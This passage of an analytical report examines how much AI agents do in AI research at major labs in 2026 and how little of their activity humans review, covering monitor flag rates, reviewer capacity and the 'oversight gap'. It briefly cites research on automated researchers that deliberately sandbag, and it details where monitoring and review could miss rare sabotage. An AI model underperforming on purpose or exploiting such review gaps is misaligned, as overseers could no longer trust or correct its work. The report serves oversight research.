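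AI companies' monitors work somewhat like that software, because they flag what deserves a closer look. If good reviewers become less alert to what the monitor hasn't flagged, the reviewers and monitor together may catch fewer subtle problems than you would expect from the monitor's error rate. The risk is larger in companies where people look at little besides what the monitors flag.

The Transmitter also describes an experiment on estate agents with an average of seven to nine years' experience. The researchers gave them property listings with manipulated prices, which swayed their judgement as much as students'. The students admitted this, but the professionals mostly insisted that they had relied on the property itself. Like Anthropic's participants, they gave reasons that sounded sincere but left out what had influenced them.

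Some habits could make approval more independent. IT之家 reports that the researchers suggest having agents present the strongest case for each option, or ask for the person's view before giving their own. Approvers could also write down what they think before they open the agent's report. These habits take time, and METR's trouble finding developers willing to work without AI suggests that many people would skip them unless their employer insisted. A company could easily spare the time for a few releases a year. But if a research director had 50 proposals to approve each week, the company would have to cut the number of proposals or accept that agents will decide most of them.

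## Company records of how much research agents do

The number of proposals a research director has to approve depends on how much work the company has already given its agents. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all published figures on this. Some are in hours of running time, while others are in lines of code, finished tasks or the share of work that agents lead, so similar figures can reflect very different amounts of delegation. Nearly all the figures come from the companies themselves, and AI models did much of the measuring.

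### Agents and hours

By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every day an employee worked, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Before June, its agents had run for fewer total hours than its staff worked. The ratio had reached 5.7 by November, when OpenAI published a second *Research acceleration* report (2026), subtitled *The jagged frontier*.

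eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains what the August figure means. It equals 24.8 hours of running time, added up over all the agents that a researcher starts and all the subagents that those agents start. Agents that achieve nothing count too.

If employees work five days a week, 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays per working day comes to 124 agent-hours a week. Dividing by the 168 hours in a week gives an average of about 0.74 agents running at any moment for each employee. A ratio of 5.7 gives about 1.4. These figures are averages over everyone in the research organisation, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure, but a researcher at the 90th percentile used roughly twelve times as much agent computing in August as the median researcher.

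Pistillo and colleagues cite a figure for Anthropic of about 30,000 agents at any one time, which seems much higher than OpenAI's use would suggest. At OpenAI's November ratio, a company would need a research staff of about 22,000 to keep that many agents running around the clock, and AI companies have only a few thousand researchers. Anthropic may use agents far more heavily, or it may count them differently. Claude sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for a person, so if the 30,000 include waiting agents, only about 6,000 would be working at any moment. At OpenAI's ratio, that would take a research staff of about 4,400. The 200,000 agents in *AI 2027* would then be more than 30 times as many as Anthropic had working in August, although the forecast sets that number in March 2027 and agent use is growing fast.

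### What the agents are asked to do

OpenAI sorted its coding agents' output using Epoch AI's list of research tasks. In January 2026, the largest category was code for research and infrastructure. By August, every category had grown, especially technical help and monitoring training runs, but high-level planning still made up a minimal share.

OpenAI measured output in tokens, so this is weaker evidence than it seems that people still do the planning. An agent can recommend dropping an experiment in one sentence, while the code for that experiment may run to thousands of lines, so planning would be a small share of the tokens even if agents made many of the plans. OpenAI says that people still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. It could support this by counting how many experiments agents first suggested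 and how many of those suggestions people changed or rejected.

Some evidence of the growth in technical help from AI doesn't depend on an AI model's classification. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in one of the main internal technical support channels also fell, and as far as OpenAI knows, the questions didn't move to another channel staffed by people. *When AI builds itself* quotes an Anthropic employee who says small favours between colleagues used to hold work together. Claude is faster and leaves no one owing a favour, but the employee calls each request that goes to it "a lost bid for human collaboration". Researchers who no longer bring each other their problems may also know less about what is going wrong elsewhere in the company.

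Google DeepMind lets AI agents make some decisions about what research to do. *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute* (Faisal, 2026) reports that agents control part of the company's computing power and use it to choose and run experiments for the next Gemini model. Its source is Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads the development of Gemini and also said that full recursive self-improvement was still far away. DeepMind has not disclosed which experiments the agents may choose or how much computing power they control. The amount matters because 1% of the total would be a trial, while 30% would mean that agents were setting a good part of the research agenda.

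Anthropic has tested how well Claude chooses what to do next in research. It took 129 moments from real research sessions when a person had gone in an unproductive direction. It showed models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the person had the better idea. Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. Anthropic acknowledges that this isn't a fair contest, because it picked moments when the person had chosen badly. A model could win most of these comparisons and still choose worse than the same researchers usually do. The improvement between models is more informative, though with 129 cases the margin of error on each figure is about eight percentage points.

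### How often agents finish without help

OpenAI also estimates how often its agents succeed. An AI classifier reads the records of researchers' sessions, estimates how long a person would have needed for the task and judges whether the agent completed it. OpenAI leaves out sessions whose outcome is uncertain. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the share of tasks that agents completed with no human intervention:

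| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

METR's time-horizon curve can be used to convert these rates into task lengths. If the two bands represent tasks of about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the 50% horizon, the task length at which agents succeed half the time, rose from about 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October. The 80% horizon in October was 16 minutes, the same as Ramez Naam's figure for real tasks at OpenAI. The 16-minute estimate is uncertain because it relies on extending the curve far below the shortest task in the table. Even the 50% horizon is a small fraction of the full working week that METR measured for public models on its own tasks.

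The two measurements differ in what they count as a failure. In METR's tests nobody can step in, so an agent that makes a mistake has time to recover. An OpenAI researcher who notices the mistake will probably correct it, and the task then no longer counts as unassisted. Researchers also tend to give better agents harder work, which holds the success rate down as the agents improve. Errors by the classifier, however, could make the agents' horizon look too long. When METR had a model estimate how long its own staff's work would have taken by hand, the estimates tended to be too high. If the same is true of OpenAI's classifier, its "four-hour" tasks would take a person less than four hours, and the agents' horizon is shorter than measured.

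People's help makes a large difference on long tasks. OpenAI reported in September that, over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. If that was still true in October, agents succeeded at more than 70% of such tasks when people could help, about twice the rate at which they succeeded alone. A company that removed the people would lose more than half of its successes on these tasks, unless the agents could make up for it by trying again. The count doesn't distinguish a one-line hint from an hour of work, so it doesn't measure how much of the researchers' time the help took.

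Success also depends heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing inference and serving code, which runs a finished model and delivers its answers. The gap may arise because monitoring a run mostly means comparing familiar measurements with their expected values, while serving code has to be correct and very fast across many chips at once. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, quotes OpenAI's conclusion that people are "still central to AI development".

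Anthropic's success rates look much better than OpenAI's. By May 2026, Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended coding tasks that employees gave it, up 50 percentage points in six months. Both companies count a task as a success only if the agent needed no correction, and both use an AI classifier to judge this. But Anthropic groups tasks by how clearly they are specified, while OpenAI groups them by length, and a vaguely specified task can be short. In Anthropic's example, an engineer gave Claude little more than some text and access to a computing cluster on which tens of thousands of jobs were crashing. Claude found the faulty setting in about two hours, where a person would have needed two or three days. Finding out whether Anthropic's agents are more reliable would require both companies' classifiers to grade the same sessions.

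OpenAI believes it has met its goal of building an "automated research intern" by September 2026. It defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A system that fails most half-day tasks on its own can still meet this definition, because humans direct its work. OpenAI next aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and that system is also supposed to work under human supervision.

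### Anthropic's automation index

Of the three companies, only Anthropic has published a single figure for how much of its research AI leads. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how the company produced the figure. Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its work logs, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026, and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude then studied how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated each kind on the scale from AL0 to AL5.

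In August, Claude led about 26% of the AI R&D work, which corresponds to AL4, up from less than 1% in February. None of the work that Anthropic measured was at AL5. More than 90% was at AL3 or higher, so at least 64% was at AL3, under close human direction.

There is reason to doubt a company's ratings of its own automation when its own model produces them, but it is hard to say whether the ratings would be too high or too low. Claude might give too much credit to work that resembles its own, or to an employee who only signed off on a result. Using a separate copy of Claude as the judge does little to fix this, because both copies have the same biases. As a simple check, researchers could rate a random sample of the categories without seeing Claude's ratings.

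The choice of records could matter more. Logs capture an agent's work almost completely, while a researcher may decide during a walk with a colleague to abandon a project and leave only one line about it in Slack. An index built from written records will tend to miss such work, which is mostly deciding what to research, and so overstate the share of research that AI leads.

The agents may also have improved more gradually than the jump from under 1% to 26% in six months suggests. If many tasks in February were just short of the line between "collaborates" and "leads", a moderate improvement in the agents could have moved them all across it. Many tasks could cross the line between AL4 and AL5 in the same way, but that also requires people to stop approving the work, and better agents alone don't make a company do that.

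Amdahl's law gives a rough idea of what the ratings could mean for speed. Suppose that the index shows how researchers' time was divided before they had AI. Suppose too that AL4 work now goes 30 times as fast, AL3 work goes twice as fast and the other 10% takes as long as ever. The overall speed-up is then

1 / (0.10 + 0.64/2 + 0.26/30) ≈ 2.3

About three-quarters of the remaining time would go on AL3 work, where people and agents pass tasks back and forth. If all of that moved to AL4, the speed-up would rise to 7.7. Such a company could therefore get most of the remaining gain by directing agents less closely, without removing people altogether. The speeds are invented, but the conclusion holds as long as close direction takes up much of people's time.

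### Who writes the code and who steers it

The most quoted figures are about code. By May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. The share was in the low single digits before Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025.

AI also writes most of the production code at Google DeepMind. But in October 2026, as Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. If an engineer tells an agent which function to change, rejects its first attempt and accepts the second, AI has written all of the code, but a person has steered the change. That would be AL2 or AL3 on the automation scale. We can therefore infer almost nothing about research autonomy from the share of code that AI writes. DeepMind's 88% figure is more informative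 because it implies that agents made at most about 12% of changes entirely by themselves.

DeepMind also reported in October that AI had not significantly sped up its progress. Its internal index of model capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and the lab attributed an unusually good result for one Gemini 4 model to more computing power and investment. But in an interview a month later, Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor behind the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

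Part of the disagreement is over what counts as recursive self-improvement. In the interview, the term includes AI that helps scientists design, train and debug new models, which is far less than AI building its successor alone. DeepMind could also have given its agents more to do in the meantime. But if AI help was a major factor in recent gains, it should have sped up progress. The October account is better evidence on whether it did, because it compares measurements over time, while an executive talking about a series of new products has a reason to emphasise how fast progress is.

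### Problems with a fixed goal

Agents come closest to working alone when somebody has defined the goal exactly. Anthropic asks each model it releases to speed up the training code for a small AI model as much as possible while still passing a set of correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

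In a larger experiment, Anthropic had a team of agents work on whether a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. A score of 0% meant the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents proposed and tested their own hypotheses, shared their findings, and reached 97% after a combined 800 hours of running time, which cost about $18,000.

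That is 100 agent-workdays against about 10 workdays for the two people, so the agents got four times as far with ten times the labour. Their lower output per day hardly matters to a company that can start more agents whenever it likes and pays about $22 for each hour they run. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The winning method did very well on that problem but didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells, which was what mattered to the company.

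OpenAI has used far more agents on a single problem. It ran about 10,000 agents over 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow always have smooth solutions in three dimensions. If all the agents ran throughout, they worked 880,000 agent-hours, or 110,000 eight-hour agent-workdays. A research staff of 1,000, using agents at OpenAI's November rate, would take about four working weeks to reach that total.

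Nobody at OpenAI had to work out what would count as a solution, because the Clay Mathematics Institute had published an exact statement of the problem in 2000. People also didn't need to follow the work in progress. In mathematics, a thousand failed attempts waste only computing power, and whoever checks the result can ignore everything except the final proof. So a company can run 10,000 unsupervised agents on a problem like this without giving up much control over what it accepts.

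Most AI research offers no such final check. A new way of choosing training data may raise a model's scores while making the model worse in some way that nobody thought to measure. If 10,000 agents had spent 88 hours improving the next model, reviewers would have wanted to know how the agents got their result as well as what it was. But some parts of AI R&D do resemble mathematics, such as making code faster without changing its output. A company could delegate such work on a similar scale long before it trusted agents with the rest.

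### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

These figures all describe what agents do, but METR tried to find out how much faster a company improves its models as a result. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR kept a small team inside Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff. The team interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

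The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose between March 2024 and October 2025 with how fast they have risen since. The recent rate is 1.9 times the earlier one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 across reasonable ways of doing the analysis. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that adding recent unreleased internal models raised it from about 1.7 to 1.9. Including models from all developers lowers it to 1.4. METR suggests this drop may occur because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. METR settled on an overall figure of about 2.

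Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that Anthropic is developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year ago. This claim is broader than METR's finding, which covers well-specified tasks. Agents do best at those tasks, so progress in judgement and research taste may have sped up less.

METR roughly guesses that AI accounts for 80% of the current speed-up. Lorica reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If progress is twice as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, progress would have been 1.2 times as fast without the extra help from AI, so AI contributes a factor of 2/1.2, or about 1.7.

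By Redwood Research's formula, a 1.7-fold speedup in overall progress means that algorithms are improving about twice as fast, which requires serial labour to have sped up about 3.6 times. Redwood's best guess for Mythos Preview in the spring was only 1.55. Better models since then may explain some of the difference, but either the formula gives too little weight to labour or AI was already helping Anthropic's researchers more than Redwood believed. The staff's estimate of a fourfold gain, which Redwood doubted, now looks more plausible.

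METR's team also had not anticipated a substantial acceleration, according to Mowshowitz, who adds that Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Wishful thinking is less likely to explain a result that is higher than the evaluators expected. Still, METR depended on Anthropic for its data, and Lorica notes that it did not have unrestricted access to the company's internal systems or unreleased models.

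Readers have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. Anthropic's stated aim was to withhold details that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could say when Anthropic had removed something and whether a conclusion depended on it, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. The redacted evidence would not necessarily settle the matter. METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations remain very unsure how to put it together.

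Anthropic's public and private statements can be compared on one point. Its public risk report of August 2026 said that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the overall speed-up exceeded a factor of 2. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

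Anthropic's public sentence was accurate, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean 1.3. The difference mattered because Anthropic uses an early-warning threshold for automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

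Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk teams, so that they can monitor figures such as its automation index. The evaluators could have people check Claude's ratings, count working agents separately from waiting ones, and compare what the company publishes with what it knows. The public will learn less from them if Anthropic keeps the right to redact what they write.

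## Company records of how much people check

A company with spare chips can start more agents at any time, but someone has to give them work, answer their questions and judge the results. Sceptics of a quick handover expect this supervision to limit how many agents a company can use, but it does so only while the company requires it. Agents at Anthropic spend most of their time waiting for people, which suggests that the company does require it. But people there read only about one in a million of the agents' transcripts (records of individual sessions) to check for misbehaviour, which suggests that the company has already given up much of the supervision.

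### Anthropic's study of its own staff

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) examines how the company's jobs changed as agents spread through it. According to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, the researchers used employment records, data on AI use, measures of output, staff surveys, internal messages, calendars, hiring scorecards and 17 in-depth interviews.

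*Anthropic 사내 고용 변化* (2026) reports that in August 2026, interactive agents, which employees direct, worked six hours for every hour that employees worked, and 19 hours in the research organisation. Both ratios leave out agents that run entirely on their own, and may include time that agents spent waiting. If they do, and research agents wait as much as the rest, the 19 hours contain 3.8 hours of work, close to the 3.1 that OpenAI reported for its own research organisation that month.

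This study also found that Claude sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for a person. The title of *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) comes from an employee's description of the job. An engineer compared it to looking after children, one of whom wants a juice box opened as urgently as another wants help with a bleeding finger. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) points out that agents are bad at signalling how urgent a request is, because they have no good model of what the engineer is busy with. So the engineer has to look at every request to find out which ones matter.

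Wilmers and colleagues call the work of managing agents "meta-work", which includes writing instructions for groups of agents, building tools to monitor them and reviewing their performance. Its share of employees' interactive sessions rose from 10% to 22% in about a year and was highest in infrastructure, at 29%. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) gives the 22% as a share of employees' time, but a session can last two minutes or half a day, so the share of hours could be quite different. In a staff survey in April, 20% said their work had changed from doing tasks to managing several Claudes, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic报告* (2026).

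Outside researchers told the Guardian they doubted the motives behind the study and its framing, as Anthropic was about to sell shares. A company that sells agents has a reason to describe people as the bottleneck, but its customers may dislike learning that the agents need so much supervision.

### How many agents one person can keep busy

Suppose an agent works alone for *w* minutes, then needs *a* minutes of somebody's attention before it can continue. One person can keep (*w* + *a*)/*a* agents busy if that person does nothing else and the requests never arrive at the same time.

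| Time an agent works alone | Agents per person if a request takes 2 minutes | If a request takes 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 6 | 2 |
| 1 hour | 31 | 7 |
| 8 hours | 241 | 49 |

The limit that human attention sets on the number of agents therefore rises as agents work alone for longer. In *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, Anthropic (2025) reported that its coding agent took about 20 actions before it needed human input, twice as many as six months earlier. Agents may ask less often because they need less help, or because their users have stopped insisting on being asked. Both changes let one person run more agents, but the second also reduces useful supervision.

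The 80% figure is also weaker evidence of a bottleneck than it looks. A 40-hour working week is 24% of the week, so if session time includes nights and weekends, an agent that stopped whenever its user went home would be idle 76% of the time, even if the user answered every question instantly. Hochstein adds that Wilmers and colleagues never discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.

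If a shortage of people's attention were holding research back, managers should want to hire more people. Anthropic tripled in size in a year, but 华尔街见闻 reports that about a third of its machine-learning managers and a fifth of its software engineering managers said in April that they had hired fewer people because of AI. The share of juniors among new technical staff fell from 27% to 9%, while hiring managers put more weight on judgement and autonomy. The shortage seems to be of experienced people's attention, which a company can't expand quickly by hiring graduates.

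### More output than anyone could read

Wilmers and colleagues calculated how long an employee would need just to read a week's output from their own agents. They assumed 0.75 words per token and a reading speed of 250 words per minute. Hochstein gives the results by department:

| Department | Hours of reading | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
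| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

Reading all the tokens would take non-technical employees as a whole about half the working week. An engineer or researcher would have about 8.5 million tokens to read, and would finish 9% of them in 40 hours of doing nothing else.

People don't need to read all of the agents' output, such as discarded drafts, and they can search logs and run tests on code. But 250 words per minute is a speed for reading ordinary prose, and engineers read much more slowly when looking for subtle mistakes in code. An engineer who uses agents this heavily must therefore trust most of what the agents write or have something else check it.

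So far, Anthropic has found no sign that this has made its code worse. Wilmers and colleagues compared 192 engineers who had adopted agents with 74 who had not. The adopters began adding far more code, and engineers deleted or reversed agents' code no more often than code written by people. Wilmers and colleagues note that engineers chose when to adopt agents, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

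Engineers also reverse only the mistakes they notice, so code that nobody reads may look better than it is. The number of code changes per engineer had risen to 5.1 times its level in December 2025. If the same share of changes is faulty, about five times as many faulty changes now enter the codebase, and people or software must find them.

### Fifty transcripts a week

Checking whether code works is one kind of review. Another is looking for signs that an agent has done something harmful or forbidden, and here companies rely on monitors to choose what people see. Pistillo and colleagues worked out how much of Anthropic's agent activity reaches a person in this way. Anthropic has reported that its monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and that they flag one to two in every thousand. The total must then be between

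100,000 / 0.002 = 50 million and 100,000 / 0.001 = 100 million transcripts a week.

At Anthropic, people read about 50 items, or 0.00005% to 0.0001% of the total, after automated filtering and with AI-written summaries. OpenAI's figures from March 2026 imply that 0.001% to 0.01% of its internal coding agents' sessions were sent for human review. That is 10 to 200 times Anthropic's share, although the companies may not count the same things.

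Pistillo and colleagues' summary of these figures, that people review less than 0.01% of internal agent activity, is too broad. The calculation covers only safety review on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. It doesn't count ordinary code review or employees reading what their own agents tell them, which is what the waiting agents are waiting for. The two inputs also come from different documents, so the result would be wrong if the volume of activity or the flag rate changed in between.

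Even so, employees can't be reading most of these transcripts. Anthropic has about 3,500 employees, so 50 to 100 million transcripts a week is about 14,000 to 29,000 per employee. Most of the transcripts probably come from agents started by other agents or automatic schedules. Ordinary code review may not make up for this. Pistillo and colleagues quote a company's admission that its teams "may accept code changes they don't fully understand".

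A company of this size could also read far more than fifty transcripts a week. If each takes ten minutes, one person could read all fifty in about a day, and four or five full-time reviewers could read a thousand in a week. Reading all 100,000 flagged transcripts would take around 420 reviewers, or 12% of the staff, which would be expensive but possible. Anthropic therefore seems to believe that reading more would find too little to be worth the cost.

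For transcripts picked at random, that is probably right. A reviewer who reads n random transcripts and finds nothing wrong can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 3/n of all transcripts are bad. Fifty a week is 2,600 a year, which gives a limit of 0.12%. With 50 million transcripts a week, up to 58,000 of them could still be bad. People can't find rare sabotage by random sampling, so they depend on monitors to point them to it.

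A company catches a dangerous transcript only if every step of the process works. If monitors flag 90% of dangerous transcripts, filtering keeps half of those, and reviewers recognise 80% of the ones they read, the company catches 36% (0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8). Apollo Research, where Pistillo and colleagues work, has tested monitors at both Anthropic and OpenAI by planting failures in real agent records. Neither company has published a similar test of its human reviewers. Anthropic stated that it "did not run extensive evaluations" of the summaries and the human review, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for its reviewers as future work.

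Review also has to be fast. Anthropic reports that people almost always review a transcript within a week of its creation, but an agent can do a great deal in a week. Pistillo and colleagues worry that an incident could overwhelm reviewers, since 5,000 flags would take nearly two years to review at 50 a week. They accept that a company could speed up in an emergency, though perhaps not enough. At ten minutes each, 5,000 transcripts would take 21 people a week, so Anthropic could clear the backlog if it had trained enough staff to review them.

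### The oversight gap

Whether 50 transcripts a week is too few depends on how much checking the work requires, which Chan and colleagues call "oversight demand". The oversight gap is the part of this demand that a company fails to meet. A company can have a large gap despite having plenty of "oversight capacity", meaning the expertise to understand the research and the staff and tools to control it, if it leaves that capacity unused. Anthropic would have this kind of gap if it could easily spare five more reviewers and the extra reading would catch real problems.

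The need for checking grows with the amount of work and the stakes of each decision. If agents speed up progress, the decision to train the next model could bring a much larger jump in capability than it does today. The need for checking falls if agents make fewer mistakes than people. If an engineer's agents produce five times as much code, but each piece is a fifth as likely to be faulty and the faults are no more serious, the code needs no more checking than before.

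The capacity to check work can also rise or fall. Monitors and other AI tools add to it, but Chan and colleagues note that researchers may use the time agents save them to make models more capable instead of checking more. People who no longer do the work may also lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot mistakes. Anthropic's staff already had this worry in 2025. A security engineer recalled a proposal from Claude that was "really smart in the dangerous way", the sort of idea that only an experienced person would recognise as a problem. Hochstein fears that if companies stop hiring junior engineers, there will eventually be no senior ones. Companies would save on salaries immediately, years before the damage to oversight appeared.

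Companies could measure parts of the gap. Chan and colleagues propose recording how researchers divide their time and rechecking past work to count the errors that review missed. Anthropic's figure for meta-work is a start on recording time, but counting missed errors would be more useful, because hours spent on checking are a poor measure of what the checking caught.

In a June 2026 preprint, Simon Lermen concludes that automated AI research poses different risks from research by people. Its volume alone is hard to manage. OpenAI's attempt on the Navier–Stokes problem generated 130 billion tokens, which Pistillo and colleagues estimate would take one person roughly 3,500 to 4,500 years to read full-time. Reviewers could skip nearly all of that and check the final proof, but most AI research can't be checked that way.

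### Why research is harder to check than tested code

In Anthropic's 2025 survey of 132 engineers and researchers, more than half said they could "fully delegate" at most 20% of their work. They preferred to delegate tasks where, as one put it, "validation effort isn't large in comparison to creation effort". This preference makes sense because checking time limits how much agents can raise productivity. If checking a piece of work takes a share v of the time a person would need to do it, agents can make a person who checks everything at most 1/v times as productive, however fast the agents are. That limit is 20 times if v is 5% and twice if v is 50%.

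Code with good tests has a low v because somebody has already written down what the program should do, and a computer can run the tests thousands of times for almost nothing. Tests miss some faults, but a test failure is usually clear and comes within minutes.

Research results seldom come with such a test, since nobody knew the answer beforehand. Suppose an agent reports that a new training method doesn't help. The method may be useless, or the agent may have implemented it badly, chosen the wrong size of model or stopped too early. To find out which, a reviewer may have to rerun much of the experiment, so v approaches 100%. If the agent reports that the method works, the reviewer has to ask whether the measurements captured what matters.

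*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) illustrates how much can go unchecked even when results are scored. The study gave automated researchers ten kinds of misaligned behaviour to reduce, all measurable with public benchmarks or automated auditing tools. It compared them with 28 people who had at least a year of experience in technical AI safety and had written a paper on the failure in question. The scores were only a stand-in for how a model would behave in real use, and the study did not test whether the improvements would survive a lot of further training on other tasks. It checked for damage to the model's other abilities only in mathematics, college-level knowledge and following instructions, so harm elsewhere could have gone unnoticed.

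More tests could fill each of these gaps, but somebody has to think of them and pay for them. Some safety questions may have no acceptable test. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) cites an argument that alignment research may be harder to automate than capabilities research because some of its tasks are "unsafe to verify". For example, checking directly whether a model would abuse control of a company's servers would require giving it that control. The paper also cites work by Anthropic on automated researchers that "subtly sandbag", meaning that they deliberately do worse than they could. Reviewers who can't rule this out have to consider it as a possible explanation for every disappointing result.

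Chan and colleagues conclude that if safety is harder to measure than capability, safety research may also be harder to speed up. A company that delegated only what it could check easily would first hand over its work on faster code and higher benchmark scores. Its safety research would stay closer to human speed or go ahead with weaker checks.

### Whether overhead limits agents or disappears

The agents that wait for people are mostly not the ones with very low review rates. Agents wait when an employee is directing them, and those employees still answer questions and make choices. Agents that run on their own don't wait for anyone and aren't counted in the six-to-one ratio. Management overhead can therefore slow the agents that employees direct while the group that runs on its own keeps growing.

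Even the agents that people direct are getting less human attention per hour of work. In March 2026, the hours worked by both groups of agents together passed employees' hours for the first time. By August, directed agents alone worked six times as many hours as employees. If employees spent the same share of their time on directed agents in both months, each hour of those agents' work got at most about a sixth as much attention in August as in March, or about a third if employees doubled that share. Better agents may have needed less attention, but the number of agents kept growing even as attention became scarcer.

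The rise in meta-work also fits this, although sceptics could point out that it means employees are spending more of their sessions managing agents. Hochstein's examples of meta-work include an agent that sorts other agents' requests, and having one agent review another's output. Building such systems takes time at first but later reduces the need for human supervision.

Anthropic's calendar records are better evidence for the sceptics. Technical employees who manage nobody spend 16% more time in meetings than a year ago, which the company explains by saying that trust and accountability between people matter. Agents have taken over much of the coding, and employees seem to be using some of the time saved to decide together what to do. Nothing in the records suggests that the time people spend coordinating is shrinking.

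Overhead will probably last longest where checking takes a lot of work, which includes much of the research that takeover scenarios are about. When a company's staff have no time left to check that research, the company must either leave agents idle or accept work that nobody has properly checked. Anthropic could show which it is choosing by publishing how many hours its fully autonomous agents work, with separate figures for work that tests can check and work that depends on judgement.

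## Company records of how computing power is spent

Agents that needed no supervision would still need chips to run on, and more chips to test their ideas. The largest AI companies spend tens of billions of dollars a year on computing. That is enough to run ten thousand agents around the clock, but not enough for each agent to run a large experiment.

### Four uses for the same chips

A company can use its chips to serve customers, run its own agents, test research ideas or do the final training run of a model it plans to release. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log and publish how they divide their chips among uses, so that outsiders could verify a slowdown in AI development. Their category "internal inference" includes coding agents, safety tests and the attempts that models make at tasks during reinforcement learning. A company could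 therefore report a large rise in internal inference without putting more agents to work.

In the best public estimate, Epoch AI put OpenAI's spending on R&D compute in 2024 at around $5 billion, of which only about $500 million went on the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, basic research and the generation of synthetic training data. Inference, which is mostly serving customers, cost another $1.8 billion, according to press reports that Epoch AI used. Cancelling all the final training runs would have left only 11% more compute for the rest of R&D. Epoch AI finds the same pattern at other AI companies.

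According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. If R&D still received the same share as in 2024, it would get about $37 billion of that. The share may well have fallen, since OpenAI now has many more customers to serve. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

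Anthropic has published a more recent split, for the week of 13 to 20 July. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that about 6% of Anthropic's R&D compute went to safety work and about 12% to AI-driven R&D. The 12% could be the compute used to run the agents, the compute used by the experiments they launched, or both. One week is also a poor guide to a year, because a single large training run can distort that week's percentages.

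Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D work in August, according to an index that weights tasks by human working time. If the 12% includes agents' experiments, AI led a larger share of the work than of the computing. People may be keeping the runs that use the most computing power for themselves, or agents may do more of the work that needs little, such as writing code. The two figures come from different months and use different definitions, so the comparison is only suggestive.

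### The bill for agents

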